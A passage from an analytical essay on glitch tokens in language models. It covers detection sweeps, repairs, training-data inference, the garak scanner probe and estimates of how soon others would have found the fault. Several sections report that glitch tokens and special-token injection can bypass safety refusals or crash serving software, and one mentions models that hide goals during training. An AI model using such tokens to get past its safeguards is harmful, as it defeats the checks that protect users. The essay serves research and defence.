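Developers can now repair many glitch tokens without retraining the model. GlitchProber corrects activity in the model's middle layers, and GlitchEdit, an earlier tool by Tang's group, mixes a faulty token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. GlitchPatch leaves the model unchanged. It searches in advance for a sequence of healthy tokens that spells the same string, then substitutes that sequence whenever the glitch token appears. On the ten models, this cut the average share of tokens that failed any task from 14.9 to 2.3 per cent. It also avoids the damage that Tang and colleagues saw when they deleted merge rules, because normal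 tokens keep their usual encoding.

### Reading a vocabulary for its training data

Most of these studies aimed to make models more reliable. Other people study the same tokens to learn how a company trained its model, because an under-trained token can be a trace of text that the company left out of the training data.

Waligóra looked up some of GPT-4's glitch tokens and found them in documentation for Apple's and Microsoft's programming tools. He tentatively suggested that OpenAI had used this kind of material for the tokenizer and removed part of it before training the model. Land and Bartolo used glitch tokens to investigate whether Mistral's closed "medium" model derived from Llama 2 70B, as a leak had suggested it might. The model did fail to repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2.

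In 2025 Lennart Finke analyzed gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. Tang and colleagues cite it as evidence that GPT-5 has glitch tokens too. Open weights help because outsiders can pick out suspicious tokens in an open model and then try the same strings on a closed model from the same company.

Someone examining a model for traces of its training data could also miss the glitch tokens, because the most obvious traces come from text the model saw often. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analyses the output table of Qwen2.5-1.5B by finding the directions in which its vectors vary most. Some of the strongest directions pick out groups of ethically troubling words. The paper attributes these to over-representation in the training text and contrasts them with glitch tokens, which come from under-representation. But if thousands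 of unused tokens share one output direction, as Land and Bartolo's account implies, that direction might also stand out in this analysis. An auditor investigating training data therefore had a fair chance of coming across the glitch tokens.

### What an audit for misuse would check

An auditor worried about misuse would probably start with control tokens, which are reserved to mark where a message begins or ends. If a service accepts these tokens in a user's text, an attacker may be able to fake a message or make the software malfunction. *Token Injection*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025, showed that a prompt made only of special tokens could crash the software that runs a model. The attack worked through ordinary input and needed no login.

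Under-trained tokens are less obvious candidates for such a list because they look like ordinary text, and nothing about a Reddit username suggests that it could get past a safety rule. An audit of control tokens might still lead to them, because many reserved markers are themselves untrained. Land and Bartolo found 1,542 untrained special tokens in Jamba. An auditor who saw a model misbehave on several of these might check which other tokens it had never learned. This was much less likely to happen with GPT-2, whose only special token was its end-of-text marker.

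Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, report that simple attacks with glitch tokens can bypass the safety training of many models, and that a token found in one model can work on others. They told nine companies about their findings, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They call their detection method, GlitchQuiz, a red-teaming framework. The later *GlitchPatch* study used it to put every token in the vocabulary through the same three tasks, so it is also a vocabulary sweep.

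The size of the danger depends on the test. In that paper the models gave unsafe answers 96 per cent of the time before repair, but when the same group inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model for *GlitchPatch*, the figure was 23 per cent. The GlitchPatch repair, which changes how the model receives the string but not the string itself, reduced the unsafe share to 6 per cent. That drop of about 17 percentage points is good evidence that the tokens, and not just the odd-looking text, weakened the models' refusals.

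Security companies now treat glitch tokens as a known weakness. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, published in May 2026 by Kenneth Yeung of the security firm HiddenLayer, lists them among attacks on tokenizers, along with invisible Unicode characters and a trick for getting text past security classifiers. The commercial testing tool described in Mindgard's *Prompt Injection* prompts a model to repeat strings already known to cause glitches.

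### When glitch tokens reached a security scanner

The open-source scanner garak shows fairly precisely when one group of security testers took up the idea. It sends a model thousands of prompts, grouped into probes for particular weaknesses, and checks the answers automatically. The first release, in June 2023, had probes for insults, false claims, malicious code signatures and several ways of overriding a model's instructions. The description in PyPI's *garak, an llm vulnerability scanner* mentions no check of the tokenizer.

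*garak*'s developers probably added a glitch-token probe to the scanner a month after its first release, and a little over five months after Rumbelow and Watkins's post. The changelog reproduced by Safety CLI lists the probe in the release after the one that wished users a happy Fourth of July, and piwheels' *garak* listing dates the later release to 12 July 2023.

The garak probe is clearly based on the 2023 post, since its documentation page links to the post and its token list includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", " petertodd" and " davidjl". The probe uses six differently worded requests to ask a model to repeat strings from the list. It is off by default, and its normal version uses only 100 of the strings to save time.

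A fixed list of known glitch tokens is a poor way to audit a new model. If the model has a different vocabulary, its tokenizer will probably split " SolidGoldMagikarp" into ordinary tokens, and the model will repeat the string without trouble. The model can therefore pass the probe and still have thousands of other glitch tokens. A scanner would have to read the model's own vocabulary to find them, as a sweep does.

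Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, say that a scanner should help people discover unknown problems as well as test for known ones. The tool includes a chatbot that adapts its attacks to the target model's answers. But one of the things the chatbot tries to elicit is toxic output, and that search has the same difficulty as the earlier red-teaming studies. Most of the other probes the paper describes repeat attacks that were already published. In the case of glitch tokens, the scanner didn't make the discovery, but it usefully spread it to security testers who might not have read LessWrong.

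### Complaints about tokenizers before 2023

Researchers had been criticising tokenizers for years before the discovery. Bostrom and Durrett argued in *Byte Pair Encoding Is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (2020) that an alternative called Unigram gives better results. Land and Bartolo also cite them for the "junk" tokens that BPE leaves behind. They had therefore seen part of the cause and many of the milder strings, but they were comparing whole models' performance and did not test how a model responds to a junk token.

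In the same year, Provilkov and colleagues proposed BPE-dropout, which varies how the tokenizer splits the training text, so the model trains on fragments that would otherwise be rare. Land and Bartolo mention it as a way to compensate for under-trained fragments. A developer who used it might have prevented some glitch tokens without noticing them. It would not have helped with " SolidGoldMagikarp" in a model whose training text never contained the name, because there would have been nothing to split.

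The theory was also nearly complete by 2021. Land and Bartolo take their explanation of why unused tokens drift in a common direction from *Too much in common*, which Biś and colleagues published that year. With that explanation and GPT-2's public weights, someone could have built a version of Land and Bartolo's ranking two years before glitch tokens were discovered.

These critics cared about rare tokens mainly because a junk token wastes a place in the vocabulary. As in the work on crowded embeddings, they usually measured average performance, which never requires anyone to type the token into a prompt.

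### Where the later audits got the idea

Nearly every later study has a visible link to the 2023 posts.

| Work | Main purpose | Link to the 2023 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fell's search, 2023 | finding more glitch tokens | follows them up, as its title indicates |
| garak's glitch probe, 2023 | security | links to the first post and uses strings from it |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | reliability | uses the name "glitch token" and " TheNitrome" as its example |
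| Land and Bartolo, 2024 | reliability | cites both authors' posts and takes its title from the best-known token |
| Waligóra, 2024 | reliability | begins its account of earlier work with the first post |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | reliability | traces the phenomenon to LessWrong |
| *GlitchMiner*, 2024 | reliability | says the posts popularised the repetition test |
| Tang and colleagues, *GlitchPatch*, 2026 | repair | builds on Land and Bartolo and on Li and colleagues |

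Li and colleagues almost certainly knew the LessWrong posts, though their link to them is the least direct. Their example comes from the list of tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins made famous, and several members of Li's team also worked on GlitchProber, which traces the subject to LessWrong.

A citation doesn't prove that a study depended on the work it cites. Researchers are expected to mention earlier work, and some of these researchers might have become interested in faulty tokens anyway. The name and test they borrowed are stronger evidence. Most of the studies use the name "glitch token", and nearly all of them ask a model to repeat a string, a test that Scherlis had not thought to run. The test is so simple that someone would surely have used it eventually, but nothing in these studies suggests that anyone arrived at it separately.

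Cost can't explain why nobody published an audit earlier. Waligóra's sweep of GPT-4 cost less than a restaurant meal, and GPT-2 could run on an ordinary computer. GPT-2's vocabulary had been public for nearly four years before January 2023, and at least five detection studies followed within two years of the posts. ChatGPT must account for part of that increase, since it brought many more people into the field at about the same time. Even so, the studies are much better evidence that an audit finds glitch tokens than that anyone was about to start one.

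Someone working independently would most likely have started with Land and Bartolo's first step. A company that builds its own tokenizer has a practical reason to check that every token, when decoded to text and encoded again, comes back as the same token. Such a check would catch mistakes like Cohere's 1,400 unreachable emoji. But " SolidGoldMagikarp" passes it. To discover that this token was faulty, an engineer would also have had to check whether the model had learned every token the tokenizer could produce.

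## Estimating how soon someone else would have found them

In January 2023, asking GPT-3 to repeat every token in its vocabulary would have cost about $40. A request such as "Please can you repeat back the string 'X' to me?" takes about 13 tokens. OpenAI charged for the reply as well as the prompt, as a user explained in the forum thread *Prices of API GPT-3 Davinci-003 unclear after use*. If prompt and reply together take 40 tokens, a sweep of the vocabulary uses about two million:

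50,257 × 40 = 2,010,280.

OpenAI's *Pricing* page of 15 January 2023 lists Davinci, the most powerful GPT-3 model, at $0.02 per thousand tokens, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Legacy Pricing* gives the same figure. At that price the sweep would have cost $40.21, or about $4 on Curie, a smaller model at a tenth of the price. A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's post wrote a short script that sent tokens to a version of Curie one at a time, and soon found faulty ones that weren't in the pair's original cluster, such as "herical".

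Price had not been much of a barrier earlier either. In September 2022, OpenAI's *Pricing* page offered new users $18 of free credit, enough to test 22,500 tokens on Davinci or the whole vocabulary on Curie four times. According to a Reddit post by minimaxir, Davinci-class models had once cost $0.06 per thousand tokens. At that price the sweep would have cost about $120, still a small sum for a company or research group. As far as anyone knows, nobody ran the sweep before Rumbelow and Watkins, because nobody had a reason to suspect that a model could fail to repeat a word. An estimate of the delay therefore has to be based on how often people came across the fault and how often they would have pursued it.

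### A simple rate model

Suppose people come across the tokens r times a year on average, and pursue a fraction p of these sightings all the way to a full discovery. Full discoveries then happen at a rate of

λ = rp

per year. To find the chance of going t years without one, divide that time into n short intervals. The chance of a discovery in any one interval is about λt/n, so the chance of none at all is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). The median wait is the time at which that chance falls to one half:

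t = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.69 / λ.

Five sightings in fourteen months, for example, is 4.3 a year. If people pursue one in five of them, λ is 0.86 and the median wait is about ten months. If they pursue one in twenty, λ is 0.21 and the median is just over three years. The spread is wide. With a median of ten months, there is a one-in-four chance that nobody has made the discovery after twenty months.

There were at most about five possible encounters with these tokens in the fourteen months from December 2021 to January 2023. They are Scherlis's study, Leo Gao's apparent familiarity with " SolidGoldMagikarp", the r/ChatGPT thread about a bizarre mistake, and the recollections of two readers, neither of whom gave a firm date. Only Scherlis's study both has a written record from the time and certainly concerns these tokens.

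| Sightings counted | Number | Per year | Median wait if p = 0.2 | Median wait if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherlis's study | 1 | 0.86 | 4.0 years | 16 years |
| Scherlis, Gao and the Reddit thread | 3 | 2.6 | 16 months | 5.4 years |
| All of these and the two recollections | 5 | 4.3 | 10 months | 3.2 years |

Three seems the fairest count, but it is too small to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8 sightings in fourteen months.

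The value of p is even harder to estimate. None of the five sightings led to a full discovery without help from the 2023 result. If p were 0.5, the chance of that would be 0.5^5, or 3 per cent, so p was probably lower. But the chance is 33 per cent if p is 0.2 and 77 per cent if p is 0.05, and five cases are too few to distinguish between those two values. Including Rumbelow and Watkins's own sighting, which they did pursue, would bias the estimate upwards to one in six, because nobody would be asking the question if they had dropped it.

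If several groups are searching independently, their discovery rates add. Two groups with median waits of two and three years would together have a median wait of 1.2 years. The first discovery by any route should therefore come sooner than the estimate for each single route, though adding the rates overstates the difference if the groups read the same forums.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

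Starting the fourteen-month period with Scherlis's sighting overstates the rate, because a period chosen to start with an event always contains at least one. Counting from 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2's vocabulary, to January 2023 gives three sightings in about four years, or 0.75 a year. With p at 0.2, the median wait becomes 4.6 years.

If λ had been 0.86, one of the more optimistic values, throughout those four years, the chance that nobody else would make a full discovery was about 3 per cent. The median wait of ten months that this rate implies is therefore hard to believe for the whole period. It is easier to believe for the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, when far more people began typing strings into a model that followed instructions well enough for a wrong answer to look odd.

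Suppose, for illustration, that the launch raised λ from 0.1 to 1 a year. The chance of no discovery between the publication of GPT-2's vocabulary and the launch would then be about 68 per cent, so the lack of one would be unsurprising. The median wait after the launch would be just over eight months, until August 2023. Several years without a discovery therefore do not rule out one soon after the launch.

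However, the launch probably raised r by much more than it raised λ, because most of the new users knew nothing about tokenizers and would have followed up on a smaller fraction of what they saw. Even specialists missed glitch tokens. The day after the post came out, a researcher at DeepMind shared a screenshot in which a model associated " petertodd" with "uyomi". Watkins recognised "uyomi" as another glitch token, but didn't think the researcher had.

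However, users could notice the fault in more than one product. A reader was surprised to find that the chatbot on you.com, a search engine, also treated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", and wondered whether it shared a vocabulary with ChatGPT or was built on it. People could dismiss a strange substitution by one chatbot as unreliability, but two products that make the same substitution must have something in common, and the vocabulary is an obvious candidate to anyone who knows that models have one.

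The count of sightings could also be too high, because the post's publicity prompted the two recollections, or too low, because people who noticed a failure and forgot it left no record. There is no way to tell which error is larger.

The model also treats each sighting as independent of earlier ones, but people can build on what others have written. Scherlis's notes, with several of the strings and a plausible cause, had been online since 2022. Anyone who noticed a failure and knew those notes would have had nearly everything needed for full discovery, as Scherlis's quick explanation in 2023 suggests. The rate of full discovery should therefore have risen as more partial findings became public, even if the rate of sightings had stayed the same.

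### The original strings were disappearing

OpenAI was also replacing the vocabulary, and ChatGPT's behaviour on the original strings changed in mid-February 2023. If OpenAI had planned that change anyway, other people had only about six weeks from early January to discover the fault in ChatGPT with the original strings. The chance that they would have done so is 9 per cent at a λ of 0.86 and 2 per cent at 0.21. Over a full year, the chances would have been 58 and 19 per cent.

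So it is quite possible that nobody would ever have explained why ChatGPT said "distribute". The GPT-3 models in the Playground kept failing for longer, and anyone can still download GPT-2, but few members of the public were typing usernames into either.

A few of the old tokens survived the change. Willison (2023) pointed out in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that " davidjl" still had its own token in GPT-4's tokenizer, number 23282. Someone who missed the fault in early 2023 could have found it that summer in a more popular model.

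The new vocabularies also brought new glitch tokens, so it was always possible to discover this kind of fault, though discovery may have become less likely as models grew. Tang and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, which share a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The smaller model failed at least one of their three tasks on 22,026 tokens and the larger on 15,878, or 28 per cent fewer. The larger of two Gemma 4 models with a common vocabulary also failed on about a quarter fewer tokens than the smaller. Larger models seem to handle more of their rare tokens correctly, which makes people less likely to come across a glitch token by accident, but they still fail on thousands.

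A fault can be common and still go unnoticed. A later reviewer of the 2023 post explained the mechanism correctly but believed that developers had mostly or entirely removed glitch tokens from newer models. Anyone who tested a new model with the old strings would get that impression.

### How often people rediscover software flaws

Security researchers have measured something similar for ordinary software, because governments sometimes keep a flaw secret to use it for spying, and whether that is wise depends partly on how soon someone else will find it.

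In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 security flaws, nearly all serious, in two web browsers, a phone operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws | Rediscovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
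| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues think their figures are more likely too low than too high, since people have little reason to report a flaw once the developer has released a fix. Developers also keep incomplete records. In 2014, a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL for a little over two years, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the engineer, so the table doesn't count it as a rediscovery. An earlier version of the study overstated the rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it included duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had produced by itself.

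Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, reported a lower rate. They studied records of 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, from a private group that had developed them between 2002 and 2016. In the median year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the flaws in the group's stock. The figure was 0.87 per cent for the median 90-day period and about 40 per cent for the full fourteen years. The average flaw had a life expectancy of 6.9 years before it became public.

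Ablon and Bogart calculated that life expectancy with the model above, which assumes a constant rate of discovery. An average of 6.9 years corresponds to a λ of 1/6.9, or 0.145 a year, and a median of 4.8 years. Without assuming a constant rate, they estimated a median of 5.07 years, so the model fits their data reasonably well.

But a λ of 0.145 also implies that outsiders find 13.5 per cent of the flaws in the first year, more than twice the 5.76 per cent figure. The two differ partly because they cover different flaws. The life expectancy comes from 127 flaws that had a recorded date of discovery and were either still secret or publicly known. The yearly figure is a median from a stock that also included flaws of uncertain status and flaws that had disappeared when developers rewrote the code. A critique on the blog hboeck accepts the life expectancy for this set of flaws but calls the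 yearly rate much more problematic. It also warns of selection bias, since a company may share its data only when they support a conclusion it likes.

The two studies may therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest. They also measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, in programs that many people were testing at once, often for a reward. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that one private group already knew about. That group had chosen its flaws for their usefulness in attacks and may have searched by different methods. About 60 per cent of the flaws were in software whose code isn't public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the rate at which secret flaws become public doesn't quite capture what worries critics of government secrecy, because an adversary who finds the same flaw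 may also keep it secret.

Ablon and Bogart's question fits glitch tokens better, because publication is what matters. Their rate would give a median wait of nearly five years. Herr and colleagues could observe a rediscovery only while the first report was still private. Rumbelow and Watkins published soon after their discovery, so a second team had almost no time to reveal itself.

The comparison probably makes the wait look too short in one important respect. People who hunt for software flaws know which kinds exist, have tools for finding them and can earn money by reporting them, whereas glitch tokens were a new kind of fault. A better analogy would be the first time anyone recognised a type of software flaw, which neither study measures. Further examples are much easier to find once people know the type, as the many sweeps after 2023 confirm.

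One reason to expect a shorter wait is that a single example is enough to reveal a new kind of fault, and the published list had 141 tokens. If each token independently had a 0.5 per cent chance a year of leading someone to a full discovery, the chance that at least one would do so within a year is 1 − 0.995^141, or 51 per cent. Another reason is that triggering the failure took no special skill, whereas finding a serious flaw in Chrome takes an expert or a good automatic tester.

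The software data contain a close parallel to the change of vocabulary. Of the 207 flaws in Ablon and Bogart's study, 21, or about one in ten, disappeared from newer versions because developers had revised the code, apparently without anyone noticing the flaw. The original glitch tokens in ChatGPT could easily have disappeared in the same way, without an explanation. Another 13 flaws were in products that nobody maintained any more, which is roughly the position of GPT-2.

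None of this gives a rate that applies directly to glitch tokens, but it suggests that faults commonly go undiscovered for several years, even when many people are paid to find them.

### Ranges for users, red-teamers and auditors

The following ranges are judgements informed by the model, not calculated from it. Each estimates the time from January 2023 to a full discovery of this kind of fault in any widely used model, not necessarily with the original strings. Each assumes that Rumbelow and Watkins published nothing and that nobody made the discovery first by another route. Each range should have about a two-in-three chance of being right.

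The estimate for chance discovery by users, including researchers who were merely curious, is six months to two years. Three sightings in fourteen months gave medians of 16 months and 5.4 years. If ChatGPT's launch tripled the rate of full discovery, which seems a cautious guess, those fall to about five months and 1.8 years. Most likely, a user would complain publicly that a chatbot can't say a certain name, and someone who had read through a vocabulary would recognise the string. The main reason to doubt this estimate is that OpenAI removed most of the best-known strings from ChatGPT early. The new vocabulary had plenty of faulty tokens, but fewer of them may have been names that someone would type.

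Red-teaming would probably have found the glitch tokens two to five years after January 2023. Human testers would probably have contributed little, because they were looking for harmful answers. The most likely route was automated attacks like those that led Geiping and colleagues to some glitch tokens in early 2024, about a year after the original posts. The estimate assumes that, without those posts, one such study would have appeared each year from then on, and that between a fifth and a half of them would have investigated the odd strings properly. The median wait would then be about 1.5 to 3.5 years from early 2024, or 2.5 to 4.5 years from January 2023. The two-to-five-year range is slightly wider because the fractions are guesses and an attacker who found a useful string might have kept it secret.

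An audit aimed at misuse would probably have found glitch tokens after two to four years. The audit itself would be quick and cheap, so nearly all of that time is the wait for someone to decide that ordinary vocabulary entries deserve a security check. Garak's first release, in June 2023, had no such check. By late 2025, security researchers were attacking models through their special tokens, which could easily have led them to ask which other tokens a model had never learned. Someone might have asked this a year or so earlier about one of the newer models that have hundreds of untrained reserved tokens. An auditor checking a tokenizer for reliability could well have found glitch tokens sooner, but would not have been looking for misuse.

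## What the case shows about undirected and threat-directed research

Rumbelow and Watkins probably published six months to two years before a curious user would have explained the fault, and two to five years before anyone looking for misuse would have. Whether that counts in favour of undirected research depends partly on what people gained from the head start. The audits and repairs that followed would presumably have happened later without it, so the gain is limited to the benefit of having them early.

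### What people gained from knowing early

The clearest record of people using a glitch token against one another comes from the game Tensor Trust. The players got the token from Martin Fell's follow-up list, so early publication helped the attackers in this case. Evidence of more serious danger comes mainly from experiments like those of Tang and colleagues, which show that glitch tokens can help someone misuse a model but don't measure how often this has happened.

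Developers seem to have made limited use of the warning. OpenAI apparently patched ChatGPT nine days after the first post, although it may have been about to change the vocabulary anyway. Google fixed Gemma's tokenizer after hearing from Land and Bartolo, whose paper mentions " SolidGoldMagikarp" in its first sentence. They wrote the paper because nobody had a reliable way to find such tokens, so the 2023 discovery contributed to the fix. But Gemma's bug involved HTML tags, and an ordinary tokenizer test would have caught it.

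Other developers kept releasing models with the same fault. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, an exploration that Willison (2025) drew attention to in January 2025, tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by asking them to repeat tokens. The models took " Nameeee" variously for an emoji and a mathematical expression. By then the test had been public for almost two years and cost very little to run. DeepSeek either hadn't run it or didn't think the results were worth acting on.

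### Using the tokens to identify a model

The earliest practical use of the discovery was fingerprinting, which links an instruction-trained model to its base model. For the February 2023 article *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, janus and a colleague, JDP, asked each instruction-trained model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and noted which next token it strongly favoured. They then gave the same prompt to five base models and checked whether any gave that token an unusually high probability.

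| Instruction-trained model | Favoured token | Best match among base models | Runner-up | Best match ÷ runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | "dis", 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32.04% | davinci, 0.037% | 856 |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist", 99.84% | code-davinci-002, 32.74% | ada, 0.057% | 578 |
| text-curie-001 | "Go", 11.91% | curie, 2.79% | code-davinci-002, 0.0072% | 388 |
| text-babbage-001 | "An", 65.17% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% | 2.5 |
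| text-ada-001 | "Re", 24.43% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% | 1.5 |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc", 67.23% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.0065% | 2.5 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e", 22.75% | babbage, 0.072% | davinci, 0.057% | 1.3 |

The top three matches are overwhelming, but none of them revealed anything new. People already knew that code-davinci-002 was the base of the first two models, and the third model's name includes the name of its base. The article also counts babbage and ada as matches, although their margins are no better than the one for text-davinci-001, for which janus found no match. However, the best candidate had the right name for babbage and again for ada, and with five candidates, both would be right by luck only about once in 25 tries.

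The method works well on some models, but the article doesn't show how often it would be wrong on a model of unknown origin. One commenter asked for a study of this, covering false matches and missed matches on models whose ancestry is known. Land and Bartolo later checked whether a Mistral model was derived from Llama 2, which is closer to a real application.

JDP had a more ambitious use in mind. Some researchers worry that a model could behave well throughout training and pursue a different goal afterwards. JDP hoped to recognise such a model early, from its answers to inputs unlike anything in its training data, and abort the training run before the model became capable enough to hide. Several readers found this exciting, though one of them listed difficulties. Researchers would first need an example of such a model that wasn't yet dangerous. The fingerprints in the article may also reflect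 only different random starting values, which a useful detector would have to ignore. The glitch tokens offered some encouragement for the proposal without testing it.

### An argument from the case

Someone who wants more undirected research could argue like this:

1. Nobody foresaw that a model would be unable to repeat certain words.
2. People who were exploring embeddings found the fault.
3. People looking for threats would have found it much later, or not at all.
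4. Finding it earlier did some good.

If this argument holds, a field that funded only threat-directed research would miss faults like glitch tokens, or learn of them late. Each step in the argument is at least partly true, but each has a reasonable objection.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the failure

Some readers of the 2023 post thought there was little to foresee. One called the phenomenon "just some oddity of the tokenization process" and couldn't understand why the post was so popular. Another passed on a colleague's view that it was ordinary hubness. They were partly right, since parts of the explanation were already known. Scherlis had written down a plausible cause in 2021, and several papers had explained why the embeddings of rare words cluster together.

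But nobody had used the known facts to predict the failure. In LessWrong's 2023 Review, an annual look back at older posts, a reviewer of the post agreed that the mechanism seems unsurprising once it is known, but warned that this "smacks of hindsight bias".

The comments contain a small test of that warning. One reader, before looking at any data, bet that the strange tokens would have very long embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed that they had the shortest. In GPT-J the lengths were unremarkable, while in GPT2-small at least one of the tokens, "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", has one of the longest embeddings in the vocabulary. Informed people who already knew something was wrong with these tokens disagreed about whether their vectors were long or short, which suggests that the other findings weren't obvious either.

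The reviewer also drew a broader lesson about how models behave on inputs unlike their training data. Glitch tokens had led a model to spell out "nothing is fair in this world of madness" and to tell a user that they were a banana, and people don't normally respond to an unfamiliar written symbol in this way. The reviewer admitted that the comparison might be unfair, because a person can break a symbol into lines and dots, while a model receives a token whole. But as far as the reviewer knew, people who gained sight or hearing late in life didn't respond this way either. The reviewer concluded that other predicted AI failures shouldn't be dismissed merely because they sound like science fiction.

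That seems right, but the case shows only that a model can respond fluently and bizarrely to a meaningless input. It gives no reason to expect any particular failure, such as the hidden goals JDP wanted to detect, because the cause was a lack of training on one input vector rather than anything resembling a goal.

### Whether exploration deserves the credit

The best-known praise for the work came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who saw in it "at least the outer ring of" a security mindset. He said he hadn't examined the work in detail or compared it with the rest of the field. Most people imagine how a system will work well, he wrote, while the two researchers were figuring out how to break it. He particularly liked that they had used technical tools to find anomalies inside a model, connected them to strange outward behaviour that someone might exploit,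 and then asked what this implied about the model's internals. He wanted the field to cherish people who find new ways that systems break. Another reader understood him to mean that the particular finding mattered less than having many people do this sort of thing as a habit.

Yudkowsky's description fits the second half of the work better than the first, because the pair began deliberately looking for failures only after ChatGPT had failed on one string. Someone who favours threat-directed research could therefore credit that approach with the vocabulary sweep, which produced nearly half of the first published list.

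In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) criticizes the usual reasons for doing interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. In a section on outreach, he lists " SolidGoldMagikarp" among the "honorable mentions" as a strange failure that shows people how unpredictable models can be. More importantly, he grants that interpretability tools might lead researchers to problems that test sets and adversaries would miss.

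This fits poorly with another part of his article, where he argues that researchers mostly use interpretability to explain phenomena already discovered by other means. His example is grokking, in which a model suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, and he asks whether there are any counterexamples. The glitch tokens are at least a partial one, because Rumbelow and Watkins looked inside a model before they saw the failure. The counterexample is only partial because they discovered the failure by ordinary means, typing a string into ChatGPT, and nothing they had seen inside the model indicated that it would fail.

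### Whether threat-directed work would have been slower

The record of attack searches and security scanners supports this step, and a comment under the 2023 post helps show why. A reader who liked the prompt-generation tool thought that anyone trying to stop a model from saying offensive things should start with prompts users might realistically type, "rather than crazy edge cases like 'StreamerBot'". This is sensible advice for that purpose, but someone who followed it would have avoided the glitch tokens even after being told about them.

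The comparison is still unfair to red-teamers, because glitch tokens are not the kind of fault they look for. They found many problems that people studying embeddings would probably never have found, such as the role-play attacks in which Ganguli and colleagues got harmful replies by asking an assistant to play a malevolent character.

Fuzzing, which another reader suggested, is a third option besides exploring and hunting for threats. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to a piece of software and reports whatever goes wrong, so it doesn't need a theory about what an attacker wants. Ordinary fuzzers select inputs based on which parts of the code have already run, and the reader pointed out that this doesn't carry over easily to neural networks. That limitation hardly matters for a vocabulary, which is short enough to test in full.

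Most of the later detection studies aimed to improve reliability, so they were neither exploring without a target nor looking for misuse. Systematically testing every token a model can take as input would also have found the fault, and a manager can schedule that work. More exploration therefore isn't necessarily the remedy, even if threat-directed research would have been years late. But nobody had scheduled such tests by January 2023, because repeating a word seemed too easy a task to be worth testing.

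### Whether the early date mattered

A reader of the 2023 post thought that publishing earlier could even have been a mistake, because a company can quietly patch a published fault before declaring its model trustworthy. If the fault is still unpublished when the company makes that claim, it can be used to show the public or a regulator that the claim is wrong. Another reader replied that the models were already public, so there was every reason to publish ways of breaking them.

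The argument for waiting is weak in this case. ChatGPT's responses to the best-known strings changed within days, so a secret list might have stopped working before anyone could use it. Faults in newer vocabularies have also persisted after publication. Someone who wants to embarrass a company today can run a sweep and find thousands.

A better reason to doubt the value of the early date is that a curious user would probably have found the fault before red-teamers or security auditors did. The gap of two to five years is the right figure for comparing exploration with threat-directed work, but it overstates the benefit to the world. The world learned of the fault perhaps a year earlier than it otherwise would have, and developers did little during that time.

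Much of the benefit may have been to people's understanding of models. The LessWrong editors who promoted Rumbelow and Watkins's post said they would feel quite different about the future if they read something like it every week. The training programme's page for the post lists 18 citations, which is few compared with its popularity on the forum. On this evidence, Charbel-Raphaël seems about right to class the case as outreach, though that leaves out the audits.

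### The projects nobody remembers

Even if all four steps were true, this case alone wouldn't show whether exploration is a good use of time. People remember this project because it found something, and one would also need to know how many similar projects found nothing.

Suppose each exploratory project has a chance q of finding a fault like this one, and that N such projects take place. The chance that at least one succeeds is

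1 − (1 − q)^N.

With 200 projects, the chance of at least one discovery is 87 per cent if q is 1 per cent and practically 100 per cent if q is 10 per cent. Either way, there would very likely be a famous success for people to cite. But the work needed for each discovery would differ greatly. A project of two people working for two months takes four person-months, so a discovery would take an average of 400 person-months, or 33 years of one person's work, if q is 1 per cent, and 40 person-months if q is 10 per cent.

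Two near misses, Scherlis's study and a commenter's experiments with prompt generation, suggest that other projects are missing from the record. The true success rate can't be the excellent one in three that these cases imply, because people connected the two near misses with this fault only after the success had attracted publicity. Projects that explored something else and found nothing don't appear in this record.

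Someone could get a better estimate by taking every project from a few cohorts of the training programme in which Rumbelow and Watkins worked, classifying each by the aim stated before it had results, and counting the faults that each kind of project found. The count would have to include unsuccessful threat-directed projects, since those also tend to go unpublished. Until someone does this, the case can show only that exploration sometimes finds faults that attackers miss, not how much exploration a field should fund.

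### The later dispute over interpretability research

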